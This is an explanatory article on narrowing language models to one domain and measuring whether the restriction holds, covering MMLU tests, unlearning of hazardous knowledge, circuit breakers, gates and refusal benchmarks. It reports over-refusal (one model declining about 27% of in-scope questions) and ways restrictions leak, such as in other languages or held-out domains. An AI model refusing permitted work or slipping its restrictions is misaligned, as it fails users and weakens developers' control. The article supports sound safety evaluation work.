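# Testing whether a language model narrowed to one domain fails outside it

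## Narrowing a language model to one domain

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents on almost every subject that people write about. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The result is a general assistant that can both explain photosynthesis and draft a tenancy agreement. Many businesses that build on such models need only a small part of this range, and some would prefer a model without the rest.

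Scoping means restricting a model to an intended domain, so that the model fails or declines to answer outside that domain. The target domain is the field in which the model should stay competent, an excluded domain is any other field, and the original model is the model before the restriction. If biology is the target domain, the scoped model should handle questions about cell division as well as the original model did, and should fail or decline to answer questions about contract law.

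*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses "scoped" more strictly, to mean that a model refuses any request outside its task. The wider definition also includes a model that never refuses but gets contract law wrong. A test has to handle both refusals and wrong answers.

No developer can supply training examples from every other field. In practice, the developer trains on some biology questions and some questions from a handful of other fields, and hopes that the restriction extends to the rest. An excluded field that supplied no examples is a held-out domain. Yunis and colleagues give the example of a model that should only judge the sentiment of film reviews. Its training includes requests to summarize news articles, each paired with a refusal. A user then asks for a sandwich recipe, which resembles neither the film reviews nor the summarization requests.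 The test should check whether the model refuses this request too.

### Why anyone wants a narrower model

Companies have a commercial reason to narrow a model, since shopping bots give coding advice and a user who types the right instructions can pull an assistant off its job altogether. Yunis and colleagues add that a model diverted from its task inside a longer chain of software can pass its errors on to every later step. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who took up the same problem in 2025, argue that an organization has responsibilities set by its contracts, regulators and defined role, and that a general assistant is not built to respect them. They propose adding "honed" to the familiar aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest.

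Safety supplies the other reason. Developers usually make a model safe by working from a list of things it should not do, and a list only covers what its compilers thought of. Hernandez (2025), in a master's thesis at MIT, argues that this places an unreasonable burden on developers, who "cannot anticipate all the potential attacks and undesirable capabilities". A model that has lost everything outside biology has also lost the dangerous abilities outside biology that nobody wrote down. (The protection stops at the border of the target domain. Knowledge of how to culture a pathogen is biology, so a biology-only model may well keep it.)

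The two reasons for narrowing a model lead to different requirements. A shop wants its bot to politely decline off-topic requests, and it hardly matters to the shop if the model still has the knowledge to answer them. Someone worried about misuse needs the ability to stay out of reach even when a determined person tries to recover it. A method could therefore meet all of the shop's needs while doing almost nothing for safety.

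### Whitelists, blacklists and least privilege

A developer can narrow a model by passive or active scoping. In passive scoping, the developer specifies what the model should keep and restricts everything else by default (a whitelist). In active scoping, the developer specifies only what the model should lose (a blacklist). Developers usually do this through unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove specified knowledge. For example, a developer could scope a model passively by keeping biology and restricting all other subjects, or actively by removing instructions for growing dangerous pathogens and keeping everything else, including the rest of biology.

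Whitelists and blacklists will both have gaps, but the gaps have different consequences. If a developer leaves statistics off a whitelist for a biology model, the model becomes worse at its job, users complain, and the developer finds out. A gap in a blacklist leaves an unwanted ability in place, and the developer may not notice until somebody uses it. This difference is the main argument for passive scoping.

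Computer security experts reached a similar view long ago, and Delcourt and colleagues set out the relevant rules. Under need-to-know, an organization shares information only with people who specifically need it. The principle of least privilege applies this to access rights by giving each user only the permissions the work requires, which also limits the damage when someone steals the user's password. Under default deny, a system blocks whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. For example, an administrator may close every network port except the few that an application uses.

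In a thesis, Hernandez applies the principle of least privilege to language models. Developers would specify the knowledge and capabilities a system should keep, and restrict all others by default. Hernandez calls this passive scoping, and claims that researchers have paid too little attention to one version of it, editing a model's weights or internal activations after training.

The analogy has a weak spot, because an operating system can check an explicit table of files and permissions, while a language model has no such table of its abilities. Its knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights, and the weights that help with biology may also help with law. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) address this by defining privilege as the set of internal computations that the model can reach while it processes a request. A filter on the output does not reduce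 privilege in this sense, because the ability remains in the weights and another prompt may still draw it out.

Rauba and colleagues' own mechanism replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices and uses only the first *g* components. Lowering *g* leaves fewer computations available, and restoring it to the maximum brings back the full model, so an operator could set this privilege level separately for each request. The construction alone does not tie the discarded components to a particular subject, so the researchers list a separate requirement that lowering privilege should affect some tasks more than others.

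### How developers narrow a model

The easiest method is a system prompt, a block of text that the developer places before every conversation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yunis and colleagues instructed their film-review model to answer only requests related to sentiment analysis and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. Delcourt and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which the model first classifies the question as on or off topic and then answers or declines accordingly.

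Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples. Yunis and colleagues pair each question from the target domain with its correct answer and each question from an excluded domain with the same refusal, using 2,048 prompts of each kind by default. The model learns to answer the first kind and refuse the second, but how it responds to questions from other domains depends on how it generalizes.

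Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as better. To narrow a model, the developer pairs a real answer with a refusal, marking the answer as better for questions in the target domain and the refusal as better for excluded questions. Yunis and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which trains the model on these pairs without first training a separate model to score responses.

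Circuit breakers were developed to block dangerous requests. They act on the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes from the text. For accepted prompts, training penalizes any distance between the new vectors and the original model's. For rejected prompts, it penalizes similarity until the new vectors are at right angles to the old ones and the model can no longer generate sensible text from them. The model may therefore respond to an excluded question with incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

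A gate is a classifier, inside or outside the model, that rejects questions it judges to be outside the target domain. Yunis and colleagues build one by averaging the model's internal vectors over the whole prompt, layer by layer, and feeding the result to a small neural network that outputs accept or reject. Their gate needs examples from both inside and outside the domain. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that learns from target-domain text alone. It models how internal features typically follow one another from layer to layer on that text and flags input that departs from the pattern. Both gates leave the model's abilities intact, so any out-of-domain question that a gate wrongly accepts reaches the original model.

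A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts one of the language model's internal vectors into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). A sparse-autoencoder filter keeps only a chosen set of features, such as those that matter on biology text, sets the others to zero, and passes the reconstruction to the next layer. Hernandez proposes these filters for passive scoping and compares them with fine-tuning and prompting.

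Pruning deletes parts of the network. The developer runs target-domain text through the model, estimates how much each weight or neuron contributes to its performance in that domain, and removes those that contribute least. Engineers mostly prune to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and any loss of other abilities is usually a side effect. Developers who prune to scope a model intend that loss.

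These methods differ in whether they need examples from the excluded domains. A system prompt needs none. Pruning can work from target-domain text alone, and so can a filter if the developer chooses its features that way. The fine-tuning, preference training and circuit breakers in Yunis and colleagues all use particular rejected prompts, so the model may learn to reject only those prompts and similar ones, and may still answer prompts from held-out domains. Methods that use only target-domain text may instead remove too much, because they treat anything absent from that text as dispensable, including things the model may need for biology.

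### MMLU and the basic test

A tester needs questions from many fields in one format to find out what a scoped model can still do. The usual source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions, grouped into the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other". Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional examinations. Every subject has at least 100 questions in the test set.

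Each question has four options, so random guessing should get 25% right (the chance level). In the standard procedure, the prompt names the subject, may give up to five solved examples, presents the question and ends with the word "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counts the most probable letter as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything out.

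One College Biology item is roughly as follows. In a population, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele (a gene variant that affects only people who inherit two copies). Assuming Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, what proportion of people carry the allele but should not develop the cancer? The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

Under Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, the share of people with two copies is the square of the allele's frequency. A share of 1/400 therefore gives a frequency of 1/20, and the share with exactly one copy is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400, the last option. Answering this question takes one rule from biology, plus reading and arithmetic. A model that had lost its arithmetic along with the excluded domains would probably fail the item even if it retained the rule. Supporting skills are general abilities like these that the target domain relies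 on.

The basic test compares the original model with the narrowed model, both on the target domain and outside it. If the narrowing worked, the narrowed model scores the same as the original on the target domain, and outside it either scores lower or refuses to answer. The test needs the original model's scores because a low score in law, for example, might only mean that the model never knew any law.

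Delcourt and colleagues built a test on this pattern, with the STEM subjects of MMLU as the target domain and the other three subject groups as excluded domains. The standard procedure cannot record a refusal because one of the four answer letters always ranks highest, so they added a fifth letter, E, and counted it as declining to answer.

MMLU's subject groups will not suit every target domain. For a biology model, the STEM group is far too wide, yet it omits virology, medical genetics and nutrition, which are under "other". Someone has to sort the 57 subjects by hand, and it helps to separate near domains, which share much content with the target, from far domains, which share little. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs (2025)* makes a similar distinction outside MMLU. In one experiment, the target domain is Shakespeare's plays, and the excluded texts include film reviews,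 which are far from Shakespeare, and an old Bible, chosen because its language is close. In another, the target is medical questions, and the excluded subjects include geography.

The tester must also record which excluded subjects supplied examples during scoping. Delcourt and colleagues trained the classifier for one of their gates on prompts from the STEM subjects and the combined non-STEM groups of MMLU. A good score on the humanities would show that this gate can recognize a kind of question it was trained on. To test it on a held-out domain, they would have had to leave a group such as the humanities out of training and use it only for testing.

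## What counts as collateral damage when failure is intended

Suppose a model answers 65% of MMLU's law questions correctly, but only 45% after a developer modifies it. If the developer wanted to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens and keep everything else, the drop is serious collateral damage. If the developer wanted a biology-only model, the drop was intended, and the problem is that accuracy didn't fall further.

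Collateral damage is the loss of an ability that the developer meant to keep. Active scoping is meant to keep nearly every subject in MMLU, while passive scoping is meant to keep only the target domain and the skills that support it. The opposite fault is leakage, where ability in an excluded domain survives scoping. A law score of 45% is therefore damage after active scoping that was meant to keep law, but leakage after passive scoping that was meant to exclude it.

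*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a research agenda for scoping posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction. Forgetting everything outside a task should not make a model worse at the task, and unlearning one subject should not make it worse in related subjects. The post gives the example of a model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism, which should still be a helpful general assistant and pass the AP Biology exam (a US exam for high school students taking college-level courses).

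A single MMLU average can hide both faults. If a model scores 65% in each of the 57 subjects and unlearning reduces it to guessing (25%) in one of them, the average falls by 40/57, or 0.7 of a percentage point, which few people would worry about. If passive scoping instead works perfectly on the same model, so that five biology subjects stay at 65% and the other 52 drop to 25%, the average is 28.5%, and anyone who saw only that number would think the model was ruined.

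### Sorting the subjects

The tester therefore has to measure performance on each subject separately and decide in advance where it should fall. For a biology model, four groups of subjects are enough. The table compares passive scoping to biology with active scoping that removes only knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

| Group | Examples from MMLU | A fall after passive scoping | A fall after active scoping |
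|---|---|---|---|
| Target | College biology, anatomy, medical genetics, virology | Damage | Damage, except on questions about the removed material |
| Supporting | Elementary mathematics, high school statistics | Damage | Damage |
| Near | Chemistry, nutrition, clinical knowledge | Intended | Damage |
| Far | Professional law, world religions, US history | Intended | Damage |

Every MMLU subject tests reading and instruction following along with its own content, and no subject tests these skills alone. A model that has lost them will therefore do badly in every subject, including biology.

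Statistics is hard to classify. Biologists use it to judge whether two groups of mice really differ, and the population genetics question in the previous section requires some probability. But a statistics exam also includes questions about opinion polls, which a biology model could do without. I would put statistics under supporting skills here, because a biology model should be able to interpret experiments.

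Chemistry is harder to classify because biologists use only part of it in their daily work. They regularly deal with enzymes, acidity and the concentration of solutions, but not with most of what chemists know about metals. Neither "supporting" nor "near" fits the whole subject, so it makes sense to label each question separately. One person can label a few hundred questions in an afternoon.

The tester has to label each subject before seeing the scores. Someone who sees the chemistry score fall and then labels chemistry "near" has counted possible damage as a success without learning anything. A wrong label mostly distorts the estimate of leakage. If the biology score holds steady, the model has kept the chemistry that those biology questions require, however chemistry is labeled. But a wrong label can still hide damage to skills that biologists need and the biology questions don't test.

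### How much ability survives

Raw accuracy includes the answers that a model gets right by guessing. Retained ability corrects for this:

$$\text{retained ability} = \frac{\text{new accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

In the law example, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 0.5, so the model has kept half of its advantage over guessing. Dividing 45 by 65 would have given 0.69, but by that measure a model that only guesses would score 0.38.

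One way to read the formula is to assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. At 65% accuracy it knows about 53% of the answers, and at 45% it knows about 27%, which is half as many. Real models also have partial knowledge and can, for example, rule out two of the four options, so 0.5 does not literally mean that the model has lost half the facts.

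The formula is unreliable when the original model scored close to chance. A fall from 30% to 28% gives a retained ability of 0.6, which looks serious, but in a subject with 100 questions it is a difference of two answers. Such subjects cannot show damage or success, so they belong outside the comparison. The chance level also has to match the number of answer options. With ten options instead of four, the same fall from 65% to 45% gives 0.64.

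After passive scoping to biology, the developer hopes for a value near 1 in biology and the skills that support it, and near 0 elsewhere. A value below 0 means the model does worse than guessing, which needs a different explanation.

### A grid of every subject against every other

In the comments under the 2023 post, scasper suggested a fuller test for unlearning, which would make a model unlearn each of *n* textbooks in turn and record its score on all *n* matching exams each time. The result is an *n* × *n* grid, with one row for each modified model and one column for each exam. Gabe M replied that MMLU would make this simpler, since its 57 subjects could serve as both the subjects to unlearn and the subjects to test. A full grid would then have 3,249 scores.

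For active scoping, the diagonal of the grid should be at 25% and every other cell should match the original model. Gabe M proposed a score that rewards this pattern. One part measures forgetting and is highest when accuracy on the unlearned subject is exactly 25%. The other part covers the remaining subjects. It combines the retained-ability formula above with a term that lowers the score if an unrelated subject improves, because Gabe M wanted accuracy on those subjects to stay the same. A rise from 65% to 75%, for example, would count as 0.71. The two parts are multiplied, so a method that forgets virology thoroughly still scores poorly if it badly damages history.

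Passive scoping reverses the desired pattern. The biology row now represents a model that should know only biology, so its diagonal cell should match the original model's score and most other cells should drop to 25%. The exceptions are supporting skills, which the tester has to list separately for each row because they differ by domain. For example, a physics model has to keep elementary mathematics, while a world religions model can lose it.

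A developer with one biology model needs only one row of the passive grid, but the active grid could still help with the hard cases. If unlearning chemistry lowers the biology score but unlearning biology doesn't lower the chemistry score, that is some evidence that biology depends on chemistry in this model. If unlearning either subject lowers the score on the other, the unlearning method may just be imprecise.

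Gabe M also suggested that a valid method might have to keep the change in each unrelated benchmark below, say, 0.1%. Individual MMLU subjects are too coarse to measure this. On a subject with 100 questions, accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point, which is ten times the limit.

### The MMLU check in unlearning research

Unlearning researchers made MMLU a standard check for active scoping. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Later papers describe a version with 3,668 questions. Li, Pan and colleagues aimed to lower accuracy on these questions while maintaining it on other benchmarks, with MMLU as the main example for general knowledge.

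The WMDP Benchmark divides knowledge into three levels, which show what its removal method was meant to spare. The green level is ordinary science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell or the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware. The red level is directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. The yellow level, between them, is expert knowledge that could lead to the red level, including methods for rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence. WMDP tests the yellow level. The hope is that removing it also blocks the red level while preserving as much of the green level as possible.

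Collateral damage has to be defined differently for a model meant to know only biology, which should keep facts about mitochondria and lose facts about ransomware. A method could score perfectly on the check that Li and colleagues designed and still be useless for passive scoping, because it leaves the model's knowledge of law, history and computer security intact.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which pushes the model's internal vectors in a chosen direction on hazardous text and holds them near their original values on harmless text. They report that it significantly lowers WMDP scores and "mostly" retains general ability on MMLU. Later papers credit the same team with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which similarly scrambles the internal vectors on text to forget and preserves them on text to retain.

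Collateral damage depends heavily on the choice of text to retain. A common choice is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. If the text to forget is all biology and the text to retain is mostly something else, training can lower the loss by disrupting biology in general. The damage would then appear in answers to ordinary biology questions but not in a test of history.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this check. It again unlearns WMDP material with WikiText as the text to retain, and measures what survives by average accuracy on MMLU. It focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where careless unlearning would do the most harm. The paper reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. An average over similar topics is more informative than an average over all 57 MMLU subjects, but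 it can still hide poor accuracy in one subject.

### Unlearning biology with sparse autoencoders

Two groups have tried to make language models unlearn hazardous biology by changing features in a sparse autoencoder. Their results are useful for passive scoping because both groups measured side effects in subjects far from biology.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) searched two small Gemma models from Google for features that are often active on text about bioweapons but rarely on WikiText. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

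One case study varied the value of a feature that responds to natural selection and related ideas while the model answered a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to 0, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. At around −18 to −20, it was equally confident in a wrong answer. Its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30.

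Farrell and colleagues found that setting one relevant feature to zero can be too weak. This matters for passive scoping because the filters Hernandez proposes set all unwanted features to zero. But Farrell and colleagues changed only a few features, so their result doesn't show what happens when thousands are set to zero at once.

To check for side effects, Farrell and colleagues chose MMLU subjects unrelated to biology and dropped those in which the model did poorly, such as abstract algebra. The remaining subjects were high school US history, geography, college computer science and human aging. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 97 questions for one model and 300 for the other. The model probably knew the answers to these questions, but the scores therefore cover only its most secure knowledge, and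 less secure knowledge may be easier to damage.

Changing several features at once made the model forget about as much as RMU did, and it reduced accuracy more on the unrelated MMLU questions. Yet it seemed to do less harm than RMU on ordinary web text, measured by how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Which method looks gentler therefore depends on the measure. For a biology model, I would give more weight to questions in the target domain than to web text, most of which is irrelevant to its task.

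Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce these side effects with two variants. Clamp Prime changes a feature only when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero, so it intervenes less often. Refusal Clamp is triggered by the same kind of biology features but changes a single feature associated with refusal instead. They measured side effects with the same four MMLU subjects, 725 questions in all, and calculated retained ability with the formula above, capped at 1.

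| Model | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Accuracy on the four MMLU subjects | Retained on WMDP biology | Retained on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 57.1% | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.06 | 0.88 |

(The accuracies in the table actually give 0.94 and 0.89 for the last two MMLU values. The difference is too small to matter.)

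Refusal Clamp lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.6 percentage points, about 12% of its advantage over guessing. Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one score by multiplying the ability retained on harmless questions by the share lost on hazardous ones. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82 and RMU scores 0.81, so the method with the most collateral damage ranks first. A developer who cared more about preserving the other subjects would choose RMU.

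For passive scoping, that score would treat biology as "harmless" and the excluded subjects as "hazardous". None of the three methods comes close to producing a biology-only model. They were built for the opposite job, and all keep at least 0.88 of the model's ability in history, geography, computer science and aging.

The table doesn't show how much ordinary biology knowledge these methods destroyed. Khoriaty and colleagues mention college biology among their MMLU tasks but leave it out of the average they report. They also warn that training RMU with WikiText as the text to retain may have led it to treat all of biology as dangerous. Even if it did, it could still get a perfect retention score on four distant subjects.

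Human aging is another subject that is hard to classify. Farrell and colleagues selected it as unrelated to biology. Khoriaty and colleagues count it among subjects that touch on biology, and caution that it may slightly inflate their method's score because they picked features by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology. A subject that two groups of specialists classify differently should have its own line in the results.

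### A control knob and what it costs

The privilege mechanism of Rauba and colleagues is another way to lower a model's performance on some subjects and spare others. A monitor collects signals about a request, an allocator uses them to choose a privilege level, and an enforcer limits the model's weight matrices to that level. To make the model usable at low levels, the researchers trained it at both full privilege and a randomly chosen lower level in every step.

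The comparison covered five policies for the allocator, on artificial tasks such as checking whether brackets match. One always uses the maximum level, and another always uses the minimum. A third picks one fixed level that reached the required accuracy on trial questions. The last two start at the minimum and raise the level when the model is uncertain, one step by step and the other by jumping to the maximum.

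The task of comparing the lengths of two strings illustrates the trade-off. One small model reached 99% accuracy at the full level of 896 and 71% at the minimum of 56. The fixed policy reached 92% with an average level of 485, and the step-by-step policy reached 90% with an average of only 223.

These policies reduce how much privilege a model uses, but they don't keep it within a subject. Lower privilege levels hurt performance on hard problems first and mostly preserve it on easy ones, so a biology model held at one low level might fail difficult biology questions and still answer easy questions about law. Policies that respond to uncertainty could even give the model more privilege on an unfamiliar law question, because the question could make it uncertain. To keep the model within biology, the allocator would need to know the topic of each request, so the system would still need a gate.

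Rauba and colleagues come closer to scoping when they lower privilege in selected parts of the network. They tested five subject areas from MMLU: biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Lowering privilege in one part at a time usually made little difference, but for a few parts it caused large losses in particular subjects. They then searched for combinations of reductions that lower performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, without lowering it in the other subjects.

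The score used in the search defines what counts as collateral damage. It rewards high average accuracy on subjects to keep and gives twice as much weight to low accuracy on subjects to suppress. Each kept subject can lose one percentage point before a steep extra penalty starts. Suppressing chemistry by 20 points adds 0.4 to the score, and a loss of 1.4 points in a single kept subject is enough to cancel that gain.

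The researchers report that they could suppress the chosen subjects with "no degradation in other performance metrics", but elsewhere they describe the collateral damage as limited. The second description fits better because the search allows small losses by design. They also measured each loss against their converted model at full privilege, so the comparison leaves out any harm from converting and retraining the original model. Because combinations are selected by their MMLU scores, some of those selected will look harmless by luck, and only testing on new questions could reveal this.

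Despite the name "least privilege", both suppression experiments are blacklists. A whitelist would use the same search to keep biology and suppress everything else. The formula allows this, but it demands much more of the network, and success with chemistry does not show that it would work. All five areas are scientific or mathematical, so the experiments do not measure damage or leakage in law or history.

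### Whether narrowing can spare the target

The sorting so far has assumed that biology can stay intact while other subjects disappear. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt this: some skills depend on others, and the parts of a network that perform one task may also perform another.

They built an artificial task to study how skills depend on each other. A network receives 64 bits and four extra control bits. Each control bit refers to its own four positions among the 64. When one control bit is on, the network has to tell whether the number of 1s in those four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do this for all 16 positions together, so the large task contains the four small ones.

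The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the small tasks and the large one, and 27 of them learned the large task. They trained another 40 on the large task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, although most of the successful networks in the first group needed at most 200 million. The mixture probably helps because the first layer computes the four small answers and the next layer combines them, so the network never has to learn the 16-position problem directly.

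A developer who trained a model from scratch on biology text alone might run into the same difficulty. The model would miss any physics, arithmetic or ordinary prose that would have helped it learn biology. scasper raised a related concern, that models trained on strictly selected text might not be capable enough for many uses. The evidence from the artificial task is suggestive at most. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that people train successful specialized models, such as those in self-driving cars, on data from one domain.

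Most methods in this field start with a general model, which has already learned from the broad mixture, so the question is whether a developer can remove the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate large tasks, each containing three small tasks, and tried to keep one large task and remove the other by pruning neurons.

Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task restored it, even after fairly heavy pruning. The researchers argue that 1,000 steps would have been too few to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original machinery must have survived. However, in a network pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, they could often restore some ability on the unwanted task too, apparently because the same neurons served both.

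When two skills share neurons like this, a developer has to accept some collateral damage or some leakage. The amount of sharing varied a great deal, even between networks that differed only in their random starting values. Pruning removed the unwanted task completely from some networks, but in others the two tasks overlapped too much for pruning to separate them.

Michaud and colleagues then found a way to reduce the overlap. Before pruning, they kept training the network on the wanted task, with an added penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron toward zero together. This concentrated the task in fewer neurons, so they could prune much more heavily. The network could no longer do the unwanted task, even after retraining.

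This is encouraging for passive scoping, because the procedure needs only examples from the target domain. But the demonstration used small networks and two tasks designed to have nothing in common. Biology and chemistry overlap, and no penalty can separate a biology model from the chemistry it uses. In a comparison that included language models, the researchers tentatively found that pruning produced better small, narrow models than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. How much of the target ability survives may still vary between networks, as it did in the artificial task, so a developer has to measure it for every model.

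## Whether narrowing reaches domains it was not trained on

Suppose a developer scopes a model to biology with rejected examples from history, economics and computer science. The scoping generalizes if the model also fails or declines in held-out domains. Otherwise, the developer has only blocked those three subjects.

The claim that a model fails outside biology can mean three things, and each is usually harder to achieve than the one before it:

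1. The model fails on new questions from the rejected domains. It has trained on some history questions, and it rejects other history questions as well.
2. The model fails in far held-out domains. It rejects questions about contract law, although its training included no law.
3. The model fails in near held-out domains. It rejects questions about the chemistry of metals, although its training included no chemistry.

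A model can reject new history questions by learning only what history questions look like. Rejecting law questions takes a more general rule, but the rule can be crude because a question about contracts shares few words with a question about cells. Chemistry requires a more precise rule, because a biology model should answer a question about how acidity affects an enzyme but reject one about how acid corrodes zinc, and the two may look much alike.

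A held-out domain's distance from the rejected examples matters as well as its distance from the target. Jurisprudence is far from biology, but it isn't really held out if some of the rejected examples came from MMLU's professional law questions.

### Leaving out whole domains

Testers often split a set of questions at random, train on one part and test on the other. If they do this with the 52 MMLU subjects outside biology, every subject ends up on both sides of the split. A model that has learned to reject each of the 52 subjects separately will pass, and so will a model that has learned to reject everything except biology. The test therefore doesn't measure whether narrowing reaches any held-out domain.

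A leave-one-domain-out test keeps a whole domain out of training:

1. Sort the excluded subjects into groups of related subjects.
2. Scope the model with rejected examples from every group but one.
3. Test it on the omitted group, on new questions from the other groups, and on biology.
4. Go back to the original model and omit a different group, until every group has had its turn.

The gap in rejection rates between the groups included in training and the omitted one shows how much the scoping depends on examples. If a model rejects 95% of new history questions when its training included history examples, but only 40% when it didn't, it has mostly learned to reject history questions specifically.

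The groups have to be broad, because MMLU has separate subjects for professional law, international law and jurisprudence, and omitting only one of them tests very little. The developer also has to choose settings such as the learning rate or the gate's threshold without looking at the omitted group. The number of groups limits the evidence, since a thousand law questions still come from only one held-out domain.

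Even this test is lenient, because with ten groups the model trains on nine, and real users may ask about things that resemble none of them. A harder version trains on rejected examples from only one or two groups and tests on all the rest. Methods that use only target-domain text need no rotation, because every excluded domain is held out from the start.

### Exam questions for single-purpose assistants

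A system prompt involves no training on rejected questions, so it gives a baseline for the trained methods. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often a prompt alone makes a model decline MMLU questions. They wrote 21 prompts, each for an assistant with one job. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, supplies a standard reply for off-topic requests, and gives examples of good answers and refusals. They asked each assistant the same 3,351 MMLU questions, leaving out subjects that depend on opinion, such as moral disputes.

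The share of MMLU questions refused varied widely between models, from 99.3% for Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) to 69.7% for Llama-3.3 (70 billion) and 25.5% for Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 99.9% of the MMLU questions, but it also refused about 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

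This test is easy because the domains are far apart. A multiple-choice question about abstract algebra has almost nothing in common with a customer's request, in subject or in form, so any model that follows its instructions should notice the difference. The assistants' jobs are also nothing like academic fields, so the results provide little evidence about whether a prompt could separate biology from chemistry.

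Lei and colleagues also asked the questions in Chinese and Hindi. Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters refused 94% of them in English but only 50% in Chinese. A restriction can therefore fail in another language even when the subject stays the same, so a tester who holds out domains might also hold out a language.

### Refusal on held-out tasks

The most direct evidence on trained methods comes from the preprint *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024). Yunis and colleagues published the final version in March 2026. Their main comparison used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Granite-7b-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

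Their ten domains are types of task. Eight come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarization, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation, program execution (working out what a described function returns) and question answering. The other two are GSM8k, a set of math word problems, and Alpaca, a set of general requests, such as one for a lunch recipe.

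In the main comparison, sentiment analysis was the target, and the rejected examples came from summarization, toxic language detection, text completion and story composition. This left five held-out categories, including question answering, which has some multiple-choice biology questions. The researchers tested 256 unseen prompts from each category.

They compared the system prompt, fine-tuning, preference training, circuit breakers, the gate, and fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers. The trained models had the system prompt during both training and testing, so their refusals reflect the combined effect of the prompt and the training.

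A program counted refusals by searching the first 30 characters of each answer for words such as "cannot", "unable" and "sorry". Models with circuit breakers often produce repetitive nonsense instead, so for these models the program also counted an answer as a refusal if it repeated a pattern at least four times. The researchers counted the gate's own decisions directly. For the target, they measured accuracy on the two classification tasks and word overlap with a reference answer (Rouge-L) on the rest.

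These measures record whether a model accepts or rejects a prompt, not whether it has the knowledge to answer. A model that answers a biology question incorrectly still counts as accepting it, and one that outputs "I cannot answer that" may have the knowledge to answer.

A second experiment, on Mistral alone, shows how much refusal rates can differ between familiar and held-out tasks. In one version, the target covered six classification and writing tasks, and the rejected examples came from program execution and word problems. The other version swapped the two sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each method refused.

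| Target | Method | Refused in the target | Refused in rejected tasks | Refused in held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and writing | Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Classification and writing | Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Classification and writing | Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Classification and writing | Gate | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Mathematics and programs | Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
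| Mathematics and programs | Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Mathematics and programs | Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Mathematics and programs | Gate | 4% | 100% | 93% |

With a random split, a tester would have seen only the results for rejected tasks and concluded that fine-tuning refuses at least 95% of off-topic prompts. On held-out tasks, it refused 28% in one version and 52% in the other. The gate did best of the four on these tasks, although in the first version it also refused almost a fifth of the prompts it should have accepted. Yunis and colleagues rate circuit breakers without fine-tuning as another strong choice for held-out tasks.

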